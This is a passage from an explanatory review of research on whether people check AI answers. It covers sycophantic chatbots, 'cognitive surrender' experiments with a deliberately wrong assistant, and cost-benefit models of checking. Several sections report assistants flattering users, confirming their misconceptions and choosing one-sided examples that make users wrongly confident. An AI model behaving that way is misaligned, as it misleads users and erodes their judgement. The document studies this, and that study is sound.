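The specialists seem to have relied more on the AI when it repeated their error. The evidence is not strong, because when two figures are close together it is hard to tell which one a final estimate followed. The researchers also did not measure whether the specialists looked at the image again before accepting the AI's figure.

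For half of the images, the specialists worked against a ten-second countdown. Time pressure weakened the link between how close the AI was to their first estimate and how close it was to their final one, with the slope falling from 0.65 to 0.56. Their overall reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, as it should if agreement does harm by keeping people from deliberating.

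These two changes may be the same thing. If someone gives the AI's figure a weight of r and their own figure the rest, then

distance from final estimate to AI = (1 − r) × distance from first estimate to AI

The slope is therefore 1 − r, and it falls whenever people rely more on the AI, whether or not the AI agrees with them. A 0.06 rise in reliance would account for most of the 0.09 drop in the slope, although the researchers calculated the two figures from somewhat different sets of cases. Rosbach and colleagues similarly suggest that hurried specialists followed the AI regardless of what they had thought before. They also suggest that specialists with more time fell back on ingrained ways of thinking, which would be closer to motivated reasoning than to a lack of thought.

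### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied a longer task. They asked 24 undergraduates, all novices in machine learning, to repair two faulty programs, with a different chatbot for each. One chatbot went along with the student's misconceptions, and the other tended to correct them. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, so both chatbots had beliefs to respond to.

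Students overrelied on the agreeable chatbot in 47.4% of their work, compared with 3% for the corrective chatbot. Their programs achieved about 5% of the possible gain in performance with the agreeable chatbot and 49% with the corrective one. One student got confirming but irrelevant code from the agreeable chatbot and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. The student later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

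The agreeable chatbot does not seem to have made students check less. They acted on the advice of both chatbots about equally often, and about as many of their questions to each contained a misconception. The chatbots differed in the quality of their advice. An agreeable assistant may do harm simply because users check any assistant rather little, and its advice is worse when users are wrong.

The 3% also partly reflects how the researchers defined overreliance. They counted a stretch of work as overreliance if the student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception, and the student acted on the answer. A chatbot that rarely confirms misconceptions produces few such stretches, however little its users check.

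Students reported being more mentally engaged when they used the corrective chatbot, which is one small sign of a difference in effort. However, this was one of eight ratings that Bo and colleagues compared, and the difference only just reached statistical significance, so it could easily be chance.

Most students didn't realise that one chatbot was more agreeable. Half noticed no difference, and another 21% noticed only things like formatting or the depth of explanations. One student said that when chatbots agree too readily, "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". Yet when this student did worse with the agreeable chatbot, they blamed their own badly informed questions. Being suspicious of flattery in general doesn't help much if you can't recognise it while you are busy with something else.

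### Trust and certainty

The largest experiments on agreeable assistants concern personal and political questions, where there is often no right answer to check against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom an online forum's users had judged to be wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed that person's behavior or sided with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot.

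In all three experiments, people who received the agreeable replies were 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The agreeable replies also raised trust, though by less. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give these percentages, participants rated the assistant's competence 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

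All of these experiments compare an assistant that approved with one that disapproved, so, as with the self-diagnosis experiment, we can't tell whether approval made people surer of themselves or disapproval made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

Greater trust might lead to less checking. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look an answer up. But that is a lasting tendency, and nobody in either project tested whether a rise in trust of a few per cent after one conversation reduces checking. Lower trust also doesn't seem to make agreeable replies much less persuasive. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The AI group trusted the reply less, but agreeable replies influenced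 both groups about equally.

A friendly manner doesn't seem to explain the effect either. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, mechanical one, but the style made no detectable difference to how strongly people believed they were in the right. In the self-diagnosis experiment, participants found a human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy than a mechanical one, but it had no more influence on them. They found both voices fairly artificial, so a real human voice might have had more effect. In both experiments, whether the advice agreed with participants did make a difference.

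Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their preprint reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots because they felt validated, but they became more certain because of the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts. They also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

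None of these studies measured checking directly. The self-diagnosis experiment came closest, by timing people's decisions. Rosbach and colleagues measured final estimates and confidence. Bo and colleagues recorded what students asked and which advice they acted on, but a student could examine advice carefully and still act on it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust, judgements and intentions, and Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes and how people saw the chatbots. These experiments did not test whether people who have become more certain check less, though that is a reasonable suspicion.

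### What agreement is worth as evidence

Even if people do check less when the assistant agrees with them, they may be making a reasoned choice to rely on it, because agreement from an independent assistant is evidence that their answer is right.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The user gets such questions right 60% of the time and the assistant 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of cases. Both are wrong in 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 of cases, and with only two options they must then have chosen the same wrong answer. They agree in 0.56 of cases altogether, so when they agree the chance of being right is

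0.48 / 0.56 = 86%

If the assistant always agrees, its agreement says nothing about the answer, and the chance stays at 60%.

Most assistants will fall between these extremes. The table below assumes the assistant echoes the user in some fraction of cases and answers independently in the rest.

| How often the assistant simply echoes the user | Chance the user is right if it agrees | Chance the user is right if it disagrees |
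|---|---|---|
| Never | 86% | 27% |
| A quarter of the time | 76% | 27% |
| Half the time | 69% | 27% |
| Three quarters of the time | 64% | 27% |
| Always | 60% | It never disagrees |

The last column doesn't change because an assistant that echoes the user can disagree only when it is answering independently. An objection from a very agreeable assistant therefore deserves as much weight as one from an independent assistant. People in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues seem to have judged the opposite way, seeing agreement as unbiased and disagreement as biased.

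The same arithmetic can explain the confidence ratings in the self-diagnosis experiment. When an independent assistant disagrees with a user, it has a 73% chance of being right, so a sensible user would switch to its answer and their confidence would rise from 60% to 73%. After agreement, it would rise to 86%. Users who thought they knew better than the assistant would keep their own answer but become less sure of it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues saw a similar pattern, so the uneven change in confidence isn't good evidence of bias by itself. Their task had three options instead of two, but the reasoning is the same.

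We can use the same figures to work out when checking is worth the effort. Suppose the shopper would lose $6 by being wrong about the coat and would do the sum only if it saved more than $1 on average. With a 40% chance of being wrong, checking should save $2.40 on average, so the shopper should check. After an independent assistant agrees, the chance of error is about 14% and checking should save only 86 cents, so it isn't worth the effort. If the assistant always agrees, checking should still save $2.40, but a shopper who believes the assistant is independent won't check.

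Agreement is also weaker evidence when the user and the assistant tend to make the same mistakes, even if the assistant isn't sycophantic. Suppose the assistant is still right 80% of the time overall, but it is right on 95% of the questions the user gets right and only 57.5% of those the user gets wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance that the user's answer is right to 77% instead of 86%. The double discount could be an example if the assistant also tends to add 20 and 30.

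### Being misled by true examples

In the discussion so far, the assistant has only said yes or no, but assistants also supply facts and examples. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that an assistant can mislead a perfectly logical user through its choice of examples, even if every example is true.

The argument concerns a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The user sees some initial evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores the hypothesis and supplies examples of how the world really is, so the user moves towards the truth as the examples accumulate. A sycophantic assistant instead supplies the examples one would expect if the hypothesis were true. A user who takes them for a fair sample becomes more and more confident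 in the hypothesis, even though the examples would have fit it whether or not it was true.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. A user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. They think "even numbers going up by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely. If the numbers run only from 2 to 20, eight sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one, since each of the three places can hold any of ten even numbers. The user guesses the narrow rule, and the assistant offers 8-10-12.

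If that sequence came up at random, its probability would be 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. It would therefore be 125 times as likely under the narrow rule, and the user should now be over 99% sure of that rule. But if the assistant chose 8-10-12 because it fits the user's guess, the user would have seen such a sequence under either rule, so it is not evidence for either and the user should still be 50% sure.

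Batista and Griffiths also prove that, on average, a group of such users gets no nearer to the truth. Suppose half guess the narrow rule and half the broad one. The assistant gives each user examples that fit their guess, so everyone becomes more certain, but the proportion who are right stays the same.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another formal model with a similar result. In this model, each time the assistant validates the user's idea, the user offers a bolder version, which the assistant also validates.

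Batista and Griffiths tested their account with 557 people, using a version of the number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated what they thought the rule was and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot then gave them another sequence, and they went through three rounds in total. The chatbot's instructions varied by group.

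| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the default chatbot. A random sequence such as 40-12-26 immediately rules out "going up by two", and people using the default chatbot rarely saw sequences that contradicted their guess. Another group used a chatbot that was told to be enthusiastic and validating but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Flattery alone was therefore no worse than the default, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that selective facts, not validation, made people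 more certain.

The experiment has some weaknesses. More people in the random group than in the others failed to give a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), so the fall of 56.8 points may be somewhat inaccurate. The puzzle was abstract, and participants had nothing at stake. They also couldn't propose their own sequences, as they could in Wason's original, which removed the most obvious way to check a guess.

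The results also don't show that participants were reasoning carefully, because someone who gave the puzzle little thought would also have grown more confident as the examples kept fitting. The mathematics shows that careful reasoning about the examples isn't enough to prevent mistakes. Participants made the mistakes it predicts, but they could have made them by intuition or by deliberation.

So users gain little by checking each example. The sequence 8-10-12 follows the rule, and a user who verified it would feel even surer of the wrong answer. It is more useful to ask whether the assistant would have offered the same example if the guess had been wrong.

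Asking an assistant for counterexamples may help less than one would hope. When a chatbot contradicted people's guesses about a rule, they became much less confident, but they were not significantly more likely to find the rule than people whose guesses it confirmed. One reason may be that the counterexamples had patterns of their own. For example, the researchers give 2-8-14 as a counterexample to "goes up by two", which could easily lead someone to guess that the numbers go up in equal steps.

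## Does following a wrong AI answer show that the user did not think?

People often accept an AI answer that a few seconds of arithmetic would show to be wrong. Some of them probably didn't think about it, but others may already have had the same wrong answer in mind, had good reason to trust the assistant, or made a mistake when they checked. Much of the evidence comes from three experiments that Shaw and Nave (2026) present in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* as a demonstration of what they call cognitive surrender.

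### Cognitive offloading and cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, propose a Tri-System Theory, which adds AI to intuition and deliberation as "System 3". They define System 3 as reasoning that happens outside the brain, runs automatically, draws on large amounts of data and responds to the user. They count it as a system because they think dual-process theories assume that all thinking happens inside one person's head, and so can't explain when people hand a question over to something else and when they take it back.

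The theory distinguishes cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a problem and keep control of the rest, from cognitive surrender, in which they adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Suppose a shopper wants to know the total discount when 20% and then 30% are taken off a price. She is offloading if she realises that 0.8 × 0.7 of the price remains and asks an assistant to do the multiplication, but surrendering if she just asks for the total discount and accepts whatever figure it gives.

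Shaw and Nave are not entirely clear about whether surrender involves any thinking. They write in their abstract that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. But in their description of the possible routes from a question to an answer, surrender begins with a brief intuitive response to the question and may include another to the AI's answer. They have a separate name, autopilot, for users who pass a question straight to the AI without engaging with it. So surrender seems to include intuitive checking as well as no checking. It excludes deliberate checking, because they treat working through an answer and then adopting it as a different route, "verify-then-adopt".

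They also write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually more accurate may be the best policy. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), a paper about software teams, adds that people can surrender intentionally. For example, a programmer might decide that understanding a piece of AI-written code isn't worth an afternoon, which would be reasoned delegation.

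### Three experiments with a rigged assistant

In Study 1, 359 people answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers, such as the bat-and-ball problem. 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each question and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

Hidden prompts controlled what the assistant told participants about the question on the screen. It gave the correct answer on some questions, chosen at random, and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short explanation. Participants could chat with it freely about any other subject.

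People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These figures include the almost half of questions on which they never consulted it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The assistant also made people more confident. They rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Some of this increase was justified, because they scored about 51% on average across the assistant's right and wrong answers, five points higher than people working alone. But their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with just under 20 for people working alone.

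In Study 2, 485 people did the same kind of task, about half of them with a 30-second limit per question. Everyone had the assistant on all but one randomly placed question. On that question, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, so it made unaided reasoning harder. But people followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

That counts slightly against the view that people follow wrong answers because they don't deliberate, since less time to deliberate should then mean more following. Perhaps few people were deliberating anyway. Shaw and Nave do report, from an analysis pooling all three experiments, that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading. However, most of that change came from people who rejected the AI's wrong answer but then failed to find the right one. Such failures rose by about eight points and successful rejections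 fell by about twelve, so surrender rose by only about four.

Study 3 tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. Of 450 online participants, about half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. The others received no incentives or feedback. The incentives and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People who received them also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%.

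### Discrimination and acceptance bias

A user might reject more wrong answers by getting better at recognising them or by becoming more suspicious of all answers. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception and memory, measures these separately. Discrimination (d′) is how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, and acceptance bias (c) is how readily they accept answers, whether right or wrong.

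Both come from two rates, the share of right answers a user accepts (H) and the share of wrong answers they accept (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers.

Shaw and Nave report neither measure, but we can calculate both from the rates they give for questions on which people consulted the assistant.

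| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Study 3, control | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

Someone with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers would judge 56% of them correctly with a d′ of 0.31 and 73% with a d′ of 1.22. The control group in Study 3 could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, and Shaw and Nave's statistical model showed no reliable difference in how often the group rejected each. Incentives and feedback made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly less ready to accept answers.

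People accepted 92.2% of right answers and 57.7% of wrong ones. If they had just become more suspicious, with d′ staying at 0.31, they would have accepted only about 69% of right answers while accepting the same share of wrong ones.

These rates are pooled across participants. Each participant in Study 3 saw at most six answers from the assistant, too few to calculate a reliable d′ for any one person. If people differ in how readily they accept answers, pooling also makes them look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are. For example, two users could both have a d′ of about 2, one accepting 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and the other accepting 50% and 2%. Together they accept 74% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only about 1.3.

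Pooled rates can also be similar for two different groups. If 58% of the people with incentives and feedback accepted every answer and the other 42% caught every error, the pooled rates would be close to the real ones. They would be equally close if everyone checked every answer moderately badly. The questions also varied, and the rates exclude questions on which people didn't consult the assistant, so the groups may differ in what they chose to ask about.

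### When the AI gives the answer users already had in mind

The assistant's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of on their own. For many of the people who followed one, the assistant probably confirmed a mistake they would have made without it.

People working alone in Study 1 got about 54% of the questions wrong, and most wrong answers on this test are the tempting ones. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. If they were otherwise like the people working alone, roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers they followed were on questions they would have got wrong anyway. The proportion could be higher if they tended to consult the assistant on the questions they found hardest.

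When the assistant was wrong, accuracy was 14 points lower than among people working alone. The assistant's errors were assigned at random, so they must have caused the difference. They led some people to give up a right answer or kept them from working one out. For everyone else, following the assistant and trusting their own intuition led to the same answer, so the data can't show which they did.

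The test itself is also an uncertain measure of thought. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, cites an experiment that offered people four possible answers to each question but left out the tempting one. Participants took longer but still got 27% of the questions wrong, and those who took longest were no more accurate, so some people evidently think about these questions and still answer incorrectly. Levy also notes that people who give the tempting answers don't report trusting their hunches any more than people who give other wrong answers do.

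Shaw and Nave's data on individual differences suggest that ability matters as well as effort. In Study 1, people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were much less likely to follow wrong answers. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking consulted the assistant less, but when they did consult it, they weren't reliably better at resisting its errors. Across all three experiments, however, both traits predicted resistance. So users who followed a wrong answer may have been either unwilling or unable to check it.

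### Was it reasonable to follow the assistant?

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave argues that the main sign of surrender is that people end up worse off than they would have been without AI. He adds that they become more confident even though they are wrong more often.

People were worse off only on the questions where the assistant was wrong. Anyone who relies on an imperfect source will do badly when it is wrong, however carefully they chose to rely on it. A driver who follows a satnav into a traffic jam may still save time over the year by using it. To judge whether relying on the assistant is a good policy, we also have to count the questions where it was right.

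A participant who always followed an assistant that was right half the time would score about 50%. That is slightly better than the 45.8% that people in Study 1 scored alone, and it takes far less effort. It is much better than the 32.6% that people in Study 2 scored alone under time pressure. Always following the assistant would have lowered accuracy only in the group with incentives and feedback, where people got 64.2% right on the question they answered unaided. That group also followed wrong answers least.

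Nobody told participants how often the assistant was right, so they couldn't have made this calculation. Most would have had to go by their past experience of ChatGPT. If they had found it right 90% of the time, following the assistant would have seemed an even better policy than it was. Nave concedes much of this in the same call, where he says it makes sense to surrender when the AI is right, as it often is. But users have to decide whether to follow an answer before they know whether it is right.

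Levy makes a similar case about the Cognitive Reflection Test, which involves no AI. He argues that the wording of the questions works as a hint from whoever wrote them, and that some people give the tempting answer because they are disposed to take other people's word for things. He thinks this disposition is rational, since most of what we know comes from others, even though it can lead to a wrong answer, as misleading evidence can lead a rational detective to accuse the wrong person. His argument should apply more strongly to an assistant that states an answer outright.

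It is a defence of people's rationality, though, and doesn't show that they thought much. Taking someone's word can be a sensible habit that requires no thought. A user who always accepts an assistant's arithmetic because it has always been reliable for them may be reasonable without checking anything.

### What incentives and feedback show

Shaw and Nave anticipate the objection that people who follow the AI are only applying an intuitive rule of thumb, such as "the AI is usually right". They argue that people would base such a rule on how accurate the AI seems, so learning about errors after each question should weaken it. But people who received feedback and incentives still followed 57.7% of wrong answers. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that surrender is more than a rule of thumb.

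However, the feedback did weaken the tendency, since people rejected wrong answers twice as often. It is hard to say how much larger the effect should have been. Suppose someone starts out trusting the assistant as much as if they had seen it answer nine out of ten questions correctly. They then consult it on all six questions and learn that it was wrong on three. Together with the original ten, that makes 12 right answers out of 16, or 75%. People in this group got 64.2% right unaided, so someone who kept careful count would still follow the assistant.

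A better argument against the simple rule of thumb is that people became more selective. They rejected more of the assistant's wrong answers but accepted slightly more of its right ones, whereas someone who had only learned to trust it less would have rejected more of both. Shaw and Nave interpret this as people deliberating again when they had a reason to, and their figures support this interpretation. In the pooled analysis, people with incentives and feedback rejected the AI's wrong answer and gave the right one 37.1% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong only about 5% of the time. So most of those who rejected a wrong answer either worked out the right one or already knew it.

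This is probably the best evidence in the three experiments that following a wrong answer can reflect a lack of thought. Participants were randomly assigned to receive incentives and feedback, so the control group presumably contained just as many people who could have spotted the errors. On these figures, the control group could have rejected a little over a quarter of the wrong answers it followed, given more reason to.

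Incentives and feedback also improved people's unaided reasoning, raising accuracy on the question they answered without the assistant from 42.4% to 64.2%. That increase of about 22 points is nearly the same as the increase in rejections of wrong AI answers. The control group seems not to have been trying very hard at any point, so its lack of effort may have had little to do with AI.

Shaw and Nave always gave incentives and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Incentives give people more reason to think. Feedback can do the same, but it also reveals that the assistant makes mistakes and that the questions are trickier than they look.

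An experiment without AI tested the effects of feedback and money separately. In *Rationally Irrational*, Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) gave 1,210 people ten problems of the same type and then unexpectedly asked them to try again. Some participants got feedback, which showed them the most common wrong answer to each problem before the second attempt. Some earned money for correct answers, some had both and some had neither. Feedback and money each made people more likely to correct their mistakes. This suggests both could have contributed to Shaw and Nave's result, though seeing the most common wrong answer isn't the same as learning whether your own was right.

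Sirota and colleagues explain their results with a model in which people weigh up whether a correction is worth making:

value of correcting = chance of success × benefit − cost of effort

In two further experiments, participants were told why their answer was wrong and then chose between the right answer and the wrong one, with the wrong one as the default. Fewer people switched when switching was made harder, so some of them kept an answer they knew was wrong. If the same happens with AI, a user could notice that an answer is wrong and submit it anyway because correcting it is too much trouble.

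### Inferring thought from results

When someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave classified the outcome only by the person's final answer. Following the wrong answer counted as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly counted as offloading. They report surrender on 73.2% of these occasions and offloading on 19.7%. On the other 7.1%, people rejected the assistant's answer but still got the question wrong. The wording of these results can give the impression that Shaw and Nave observed people surrendering.

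A shopper who deliberately checked the discount but took both percentages off the original price would therefore count as having surrendered. The experienced stock pricer who saw at a glance that 50% was too high would count as offloading, although he delegated nothing and barely thought. The method also can't classify anyone when the assistant is right, because people would accept the answer whether or not they had checked it.

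Participants could choose whether to consult the assistant, which makes the results even harder to interpret. Some may have worked out an answer first and used the assistant to check it. Others may have tried, got stuck and asked for help, and others may have pasted in the question without reading it. These people would have done very different amounts of thinking before they saw the AI's answer, but they would all count as surrendering if they then followed it.

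Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, and their methods mention an analysis of response times, but the paper's main text gives no results for either. Those results would be more direct evidence of whether users thought. Response times could at least have shown whether people who followed wrong answers spent less time on them than people who rejected them.

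Other researchers have since made the same inference about much larger groups. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links students' use of generative AI to a decline in how much mathematics they retain, and calls the pattern "the behavioral signature" of surrender. It contrasts this with calculators, which made students faster without the same loss. But students who read every AI solution attentively but never practised solving problems themselves might well remember less too, so the decline doesn't show how students judged the answers.

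### Saying "I don't know"

Some of these objections don't apply to a later set of experiments. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and always let them decline to answer. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model, which was almost always wrong because the researchers had picked details that rarely appear in online text.

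In the first two experiments, 36% and 44% of responses from people without AI amounted to "I don't know", compared with 6% and 3% from people who could consult the AI. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
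|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unlike the bat-and-ball problem, most of these questions have no wrong answer that everybody thinks of first, so the AI was less likely to be repeating what people already believed. People also got far fewer questions right with the AI's help, so its wrong answers must have replaced some correct ones. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question and the results were much the same, so they don't depend on who chooses to ask the AI.

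Money made people a little more careful. When money was at stake in Study 2, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when it wasn't, and got more answers right. The researchers found no sign that AI weakened the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, though they had expected it to. Even with money at stake, people with AI declined far less often than people without it.

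Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, since they received no feedback and never saw the model's name. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading commercial models, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to those models could reasonably have expected a correct answer.

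Under the payment scheme, answering is a better bet than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A participant who thought the AI was 70% likely to be right would expect to gain 4 cents per question by repeating its answer. But the rates in Study 2 imply that people with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about 1 cent. People could have made this expensive mistake about the AI's reliability whether or not they thought carefully.

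The same two explanations fit the confidence ratings. In Study 2, with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People should have been more confident if they believed that the AI was usually right, but also if a fluent answer impressed them and they didn't consider whether it was true.

People can also decline to answer without deliberating. Someone who has never seen a film knows at once that they can't say what colour the turtle was. So the drop in "I don't know" answers shows that people became more willing to commit to an answer, but not that they thought less first. Marcoccia and colleagues leave the explanation open. People may have trusted the AI, felt there was less risk in committing once they had an answer to hand, or found the AI so fluent that they never felt the doubt that would have made them pause. The researchers didn't record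 whether anyone looked the answers up elsewhere, and they didn't test an AI that was usually right.

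## When do users stop checking deliberately?

Checking an AI answer takes time, and with a good assistant most of that time goes on answers that were right anyway. The shopper who would do the sum only if it saved more than $1 was following a simple version of a general rule, which is to check an answer if

(1 − r) × L × h > c

Here r is the user's estimate of how often the assistant is right, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, h is the chance that a check finds an existing error, and c is the time and effort of checking (not the acceptance bias c of signal detection theory). The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

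Suppose an office worker asks an assistant for spreadsheet formulas and believes that 80% of them are right (r). Fixing a wrong formula later takes 20 minutes (L). A check takes 2 minutes (c) and finds 70% of errors (h). It saves 0.2 × 20 × 0.7 = 2.8 minutes on average, more than the 2 minutes it takes, so it is worth making. The rule and its numbers are only illustrative, and few users probably do this calculation, but the rule separates the reasons why deliberate checking might stop. Repeated success raises r, low stakes reduce L, weak knowledge of the subject reduces h, and tiredness or hard-to-reach sources raise c.

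The rule matters mainly for deliberate checks, because an intuitive check takes almost no time. A good enough intuitive check can also make the deliberate one unnecessary. Suppose 20 of 100 formulas are wrong, and half of those look odd at a glance, while right ones never do. Of the 90 that look fine, 10 are wrong, or 11%, so a deliberate check would save about 1.6 minutes, less than it takes. If a glance catches only one wrong formula in ten, 18% of the formulas that look fine are wrong, and a deliberate check would save 2.6 minutes, more than it takes. Users who overestimate how well they spot errors at a glance will therefore stop checking deliberately too early.

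### How success makes checking less worthwhile

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a formula for how experience changes r. The paper is an October 2026 preprint that has not been through peer review and contains simulations but no data from users. It concerns people who judge claims with an assistant's help and, after each claim, read a correct explanation from another source. The reliability they perceive is

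ρ̂ = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

where ρ₀ is the reliability they heard about at the start (one minus the stated error rate), n is the number of the assistant's verdicts they have seen, m is how many of those proved right, and κ is how many verdicts the original statement counts for. The result, ρ̂, takes the place of r in the cost-benefit rule.

If the office worker has heard that the assistant is right 80% of the time and gives that figure the weight of ten answers, they start as if they had already seen ten answers, eight of them right. Each further right answer then makes checking seem less valuable.

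| Right answers in a row | Perceived reliability | Average saving from a check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 2.33 |
| 4 | 85.7% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 86.7% | 1.87 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 1.40 |

A check breaks even after four right answers and costs more than it saves after five. In general, the number of right answers in a row that brings checking to the break-even point is

κ × [(1 − ρ₀) × L × h / c − 1]

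If an error wasted 40 minutes instead of 20, the worker would reach that point after 18 right answers. If the worker's checks found only half of the errors, checking would never save more time than it took, even at the start.

Trattner expects people to stop checking gradually if they can simply copy the assistant's answer. In his theory, the chance that they check falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and it rises with their confidence in their own ability to judge evidence. If they can't complete the task without checking, the chance is 1. The cost-benefit rule doesn't include self-confidence, except perhaps as a user's guess at h. Someone who overrates their ability might therefore keep checking for longer than is worthwhile.

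### The trap

In Trattner's theory, people learn about every error, whether or not they checked, because an explanation follows each verdict. He explicitly leaves out everyday use in which errors go unnoticed. The office worker gets no explanations, and a wrong formula may go unnoticed for weeks or forever.

If the assistant is right 80% of the time, about a third of users (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%) will see five right answers at the start and stop checking. They will then lose an average of 0.8 minutes per answer compared with someone who still checks, or about 13 hours over 1,000 answers. They have no way to discover this loss, because they learned about errors by checking.

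How easily users start checking again depends on whether they count unchecked answers when judging the assistant's reliability. A user who leaves them out stays at 13 right answers out of 15, and the first error they notice makes checking worthwhile again. Many people probably count an answer as a success if it causes no visible trouble, and an agreeable assistant encourages this because agreement feels like success. After fifty such answers, the user's estimate of reliability is 97%, and they would have to notice nine errors in a row before they started checking again.

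Even users who check everything can drift towards the trap if their checks are imperfect. The office worker finds only 14 of the 20 wrong formulas in every 100 and assumes the other six are right. They will eventually come to believe the assistant is 86% reliable, and at that level a check seems to save 1.96 minutes, slightly less time than it takes.

Part of the problem is the rule itself, which accounts only for the error that a check might catch now. Users also learn about the assistant from each check, which improves their later decisions. Checking one formula in ten at random would take the worker an average of 12 seconds per formula and keep their estimate of the assistant's reliability up to date.

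### Automation complacency

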